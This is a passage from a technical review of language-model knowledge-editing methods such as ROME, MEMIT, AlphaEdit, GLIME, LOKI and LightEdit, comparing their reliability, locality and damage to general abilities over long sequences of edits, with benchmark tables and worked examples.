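Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into GPT-J, again one at a time. The model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, and its sudden breakdown came later, after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the breakdown did no such harm when MEMIT made it first. MEMIT's collapse therefore came from accumulated damage, while ROME's came from individual edits that were harmful even when made first.

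Other models may fail after fewer edits than these figures suggest. When Eskandar and colleagues made zsRE edits one at a time to Llama 3 8B Instruct, ROME's reliability fell to 61% after ten edits and 8% after 100, while MEMIT's fell to 68% and 3%. Part of the difference may be due to their measure of reliability, which was stricter than the comparison of two probabilities used on CounterFact.

### Two keys in ROME's code

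ROME's disabling edits turned out to have a fairly simple cause. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, credit a second 2024 paper from Gupta's group with tracing the failures to ROME's use of two different key vectors. In the derivation, the same key $k_*$ appears everywhere in the formula. The public code used the average key over several random opening texts in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. With $k_a$ for the first and $k_b$ for the second, the update becomes

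$$\frac{(v_*-Wk_b)\,(C^{-1}k_a)^\top}{k_a^\top C^{-1}k_b}.$$

The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can be close to zero when they differ, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $C=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and the key is $(1,1)$, so the denominator is 1.25. If $k_b$ were $(1,-0.2)$ instead, the denominator would be $0.25-0.2=0.05$, and the same missing output would require an update 25 times as large. For most subjects the two keys are similar enough to avoid this, which would explain why only a few facts disabled a model.

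The corrected version, R-ROME, uses one key throughout, which removes this cause of sudden failure. It does not reduce the disturbance that each normal edit adds, and later tests of R-ROME show that this disturbance matters.

### A thousand corrections, one at a time

Yang and colleagues repeated their realistic QAEdit test, with freely written answers, after 1,000 edits in sequence. They used R-ROME in place of the original ROME. The results are percentages:

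| Editor | Llama 2 7B, reliability | Llama 2 7B, locality | Mistral 7B, reliability | Mistral 7B, locality | Llama 3 8B, reliability | Llama 3 8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| R-ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
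| WISE | 19.5 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

No editor in the table would be usable. FT-M, which fine-tunes on the whole answer, kept an average reliability of 40.5%, but its average locality was only 9.3%. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer because it almost never produced the edited answer. The paper reports an average reliability of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M, and the average without it is 2.8%.

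The usual test, with teacher forcing and the bare edit prompt, would have hidden much of this for FT-M, which scored between 92.5% and 97.3% on it, and for WISE, which scored between 52.6% and 80.2%. R-ROME and MEMIT scored at most 11.4% even on this easier test, so the choice of test hardly mattered for them.

Yang and colleagues also tried grouping the 1,000 edits into batches of different sizes on Llama 3 8B. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, and its results worsened sharply as the batches became smaller. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and much worse with larger batches. Neither editor reached 30% reliability at any batch size. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to insert five batches of 20 facts and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch started with high reliability but lost most of it as more batches were added, and later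 batches were less reliable even when tested right after insertion.

Fine-tuning can work at this scale, although FT-M fails with large batches. LocFT-BF reached 99.0% reliability with 3,000 zsRE facts on the same model by going through the whole list several times.

### Damage to general abilities

An operator may be willing to lose a few neighbouring facts, but a model that can no longer read a passage or follow an instruction is useless. Jung and colleagues tested five such abilities after a long sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Winogrande, ARC and MathQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and mathematics. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, and IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions about the form of its answer. GLIME is their own editor. The scores are percentages:

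| Editor | Winogrande | ARC | MathQA | SQuAD 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 80.2 | 39.0 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| R-ROME | 51.4 | 23.4 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| MEMIT | 50.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| WISE | 73.8 | 77.8 | 39.4 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.6 | 77.2 | 40.4 | 65.4 | 48.1 |
| GLIME | 71.6 | 77.2 | 41.2 | 59.6 | 48.6 |

R-ROME and MEMIT reduced the model's scores to the level of random guessing, which is about 50% on Winogrande, 25% on ARC and 20% on MathQA. GRACE, which is not in the table, left every score unchanged.

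After editing with WISE, the model's multiple-choice scores were almost normal, but its scores on the two tests that require written answers fell by more than half. An evaluation that used only multiple-choice questions would have shown almost none of this damage. Models edited with AlphaEdit and GLIME scored higher on SQuAD 2.0 than the unedited model, perhaps because thousands of training steps on short factual answers made their answers shorter.

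Models can also lose general abilities before the collapse. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before MEMIT suddenly broke down, although GPT-J kept its scores on their four language tasks much longer.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circles. Each fact gave the entity one to four places from another, in either direction, on one of the circles. After training, the model recalled at least 93.7% of these facts, and its hidden states formed rings in the same order as the entities.

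A single ROME edit that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, even on circles that the edit didn't concern. False edits did more damage the farther they moved the answer. When the new answer was next to the old one, accuracy on one of the other circles fell by 1.9 points. It fell by 66.7 points when the new answer was two places away, and by about 75 when it was farther.

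To measure the change in the hidden states, Nishi and colleagues compared all the distances between entities before and after an edit:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_{after}-D_{before}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{before}\rVert_F},$$

where each entry of $D$ is the distance between two entities' hidden states and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This distortion was about 12 times as large for false edits at distance two as for those at distance one. For corrections, the distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. In pictures of the hidden states, the rings of the worst models had broken up, which is what Nishi and colleagues call shattering.

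They found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of August", in batches of four. The further the false month was from the right one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

These experiments suggest that changing some facts damages seemingly unrelated skills because the model stores related entities in a shared structure, which the edit distorts to fit one new answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary updates, because the toy model is tiny and a false month contradicts many other calendar facts the model has learned, while a new prime minister contradicts very little. Nishi and colleagues say their evidence supports a causal link but does not formally prove one.

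### Editors designed for long sequences

Xu and colleagues try to prevent the damage by controlling the edited matrix's norm (its overall size) and its condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value). They found that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits greatly increased both, and that AlphaEdit slowed this growth but did not stop it. A matrix with a high condition number stretches some directions far more than others, so small errors in those directions become large.

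Their method, MOSE, multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $R$ instead of adding an update. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so $RW$ has exactly the same norm and condition number as $W$. MOSE picks the $R$ that best fits both the old facts and the new ones:

$$\min_R\ \lambda\lVert RWK_0-WK_0\rVert^2+\lVert RWK-V\rVert^2 .$$

Xu and colleagues report a 12.08% improvement in editing performance over existing methods across three models, with 95.73% of general ability preserved.

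Stable norms can't fully explain why old facts are protected, because the matrix $R=-I$ also preserves both quantities but reverses every output of the layer. The protection must come from the first term of the objective, as it does in MEMIT. A rotation also can't change a vector's length, so MOSE can't exactly produce a target value that is a different length from the layer's current output for that key.

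LOKI, by Eskandar and colleagues, chooses new layers for every edit, preferring those whose activity depends strongly on the model's output and weakly on its input. It then fine-tunes $W_{out}$ in those layers, but only along directions $v$ that the matrix currently maps to zero ($W_{out}v=0$). Such directions always exist because keys have more entries than outputs do, and finding them requires no Wikipedia sample.

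The theory behind this choice has a gap. Eskandar and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the matrix maps to zero every direction in which the training keys have no component. Protecting stored facts requires the converse, that the keys have no component in any direction the matrix maps to zero. For example, $W=(1,0)$ gives an output of 1 for both of the stored keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and maps the second direction to zero. Adding $(0,1)$ to $W$ changes only how it maps that direction, but the outputs for the stored keys become 2 and 0.

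Even so, the restriction helps in practice. In a version of LOKI without one minor component, it raised locality from 41% to 87% and reliability from 82% to 91% after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Jung and colleagues' GLIME also fine-tunes the model on each new fact, with three additions:

- Preference training: for general prompts $u$ unrelated to the edit, the model has to keep preferring a good response $y^+$ to a worse one $y^-$. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\log p(y^+\mid u)-\log p(y^-\mid u)\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.
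- Replay: each update also trains on three earlier edits.
- A gradient constraint: GLIME removes the part of each gradient that lies along directions important to earlier edits.

These tests compare LOKI and GLIME with AlphaEdit, all making one edit at a time and testing after the last one. Scores are percentages:

| Test | Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MQuAKE edits, free generation | AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 20.9 |
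| | GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 37.9 |
| 743 zsRE edits, free generation | AlphaEdit | 53.8 | 45.1 | 18.7 |
| | GLIME | 67.0 | 59.8 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 zsRE edits, probably teacher forcing | AlphaEdit | 76 | 88 | 65 |
| | LOKI | 91 | 87 | 88 |

The first two tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the third Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eskandar and colleagues define success as giving the right answer and don't mention teacher forcing, but their 37% generality for GRACE, which rarely reacts to rephrasings, suggests they used it. An unedited Llama 3 8B scores close to 37% on zsRE under teacher forcing, while GRACE gets only 1% to 3% when the model writes its own answers. LOKI's results are therefore not comparable with GLIME's. AlphaEdit's generality of 88% is also suspicious, because it is 12 points higher than its reliability.

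On freely generated answers, GLIME was more reliable than AlphaEdit, but it still changed most unrelated answers. On MQuAKE with Qwen2.5 7B, its reliability was 77.2%, against 20.1% for AlphaEdit, but its locality was lower, at 36.4% against 51.3%. Questions that required several facts remained hard, with 18.4% answered correctly on Llama 3.1.

Most of GLIME's retention of earlier edits comes from combining its parts. Reliability on MQuAKE was 83.0% with all three additions and 15.8% with none. Removing only replay lowered it to 65.7%, and removing only preference training lowered it by less than a point. But removing preference training also halved locality and reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts from 63.3% to 1.4%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

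Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on an easier kind of sequence, inserting their 2,000 facts in batches of 100, so the model went through only 20 updates. When Jung and colleagues extended their zsRE test to 5,000 single edits, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's declined much less.

AlphaEdit fails after fewer edits when the answers are longer. Eskandar and colleagues used editing methods to correct false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, then measured perplexity on the corrected text, where 1 is perfect. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit's perplexity was 5.0 after 100 edits and about 9,000 after 600, by which time its locality had fallen from 96% to 5%. After 600 edits, LOKI had a perplexity of 1.14 and 85% locality.

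UltraEdit is fast enough to make long sequences of edits practical, but that doesn't show the edits last. In *KLOD*'s test of 3,000 CounterFact edits, scored mostly under teacher forcing, UltraEdit averaged 30, below the unedited model's 41.

### Keeping the facts outside the model

Retrieval avoids accumulated damage to the weights because it doesn't change them. The operator stores each new fact as a sentence, and a search finds the relevant ones when a user asks a question. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* introduces an editor of this kind, LightEdit, which handles a question in four steps:

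1. A search program finds the stored facts that most resemble the question.
2. A small language model reads the question together with each of these facts and decides whether the fact is relevant.
3. If none is relevant, the original model answers as usual.
4. Otherwise, the relevant facts go into the prompt, and LightEdit lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer.

The paper compares it with editors that change weights and with two older retrieval editors, LTE and RECIPE, which require more training. All of them received their edits in sequence. These are the percentages for reliability, generality and locality, in that order:

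| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ROME | 4 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 91 / 57 / 38 | 71 / 64 / 53 | 98 / 48 / 29 |
| LTE | 98 / 71 / 69 | 98 / 86 / 80 | 100 / 86 / 84 |
| RECIPE | 92 / 92 / 98 | 89 / 80 / 61 | 57 / 51 / 57 |
| LightEdit | 95 / 95 / 100 | 100 / 81 / 98 | 98 / 96 / 100 |

LightEdit beat AlphaEdit on every measure in all three datasets, with the largest gap in locality. LightEdit's locality is so high because it usually sends unrelated questions to the unchanged model. The reliability figures for both editors are probably too high. AlphaEdit's 91% on zsRE is close to the 88.2% that Jung and colleagues measured under teacher forcing, but far from the 53.8% they measured in free generation.

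Retrieval editors can still fail if the search misses a fact or the selector misjudges one. RECIPE's results also fell sharply on datasets that differed from its training data. LightEdit also needs a trained selector, but 1,000 training examples were enough.

LightEdit adds computation to every question. Its selector, XLM-RoBERTa-large, has about 300 million parameters apart from its vocabulary table. If it reads five candidate facts with the question, at 40 tokens each, it needs about 60 billion multiplications. Adding one 15-token fact to the prompt of an eight-billion-parameter model takes another 120 billion. That model needs about 240 billion for a 20-token question and a 10-token answer, so a question about an edited fact takes roughly 75% more computation, and an unrelated question takes 25% more. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the same extra work would add only about 2%, provided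 that the selector reads just the latest question.
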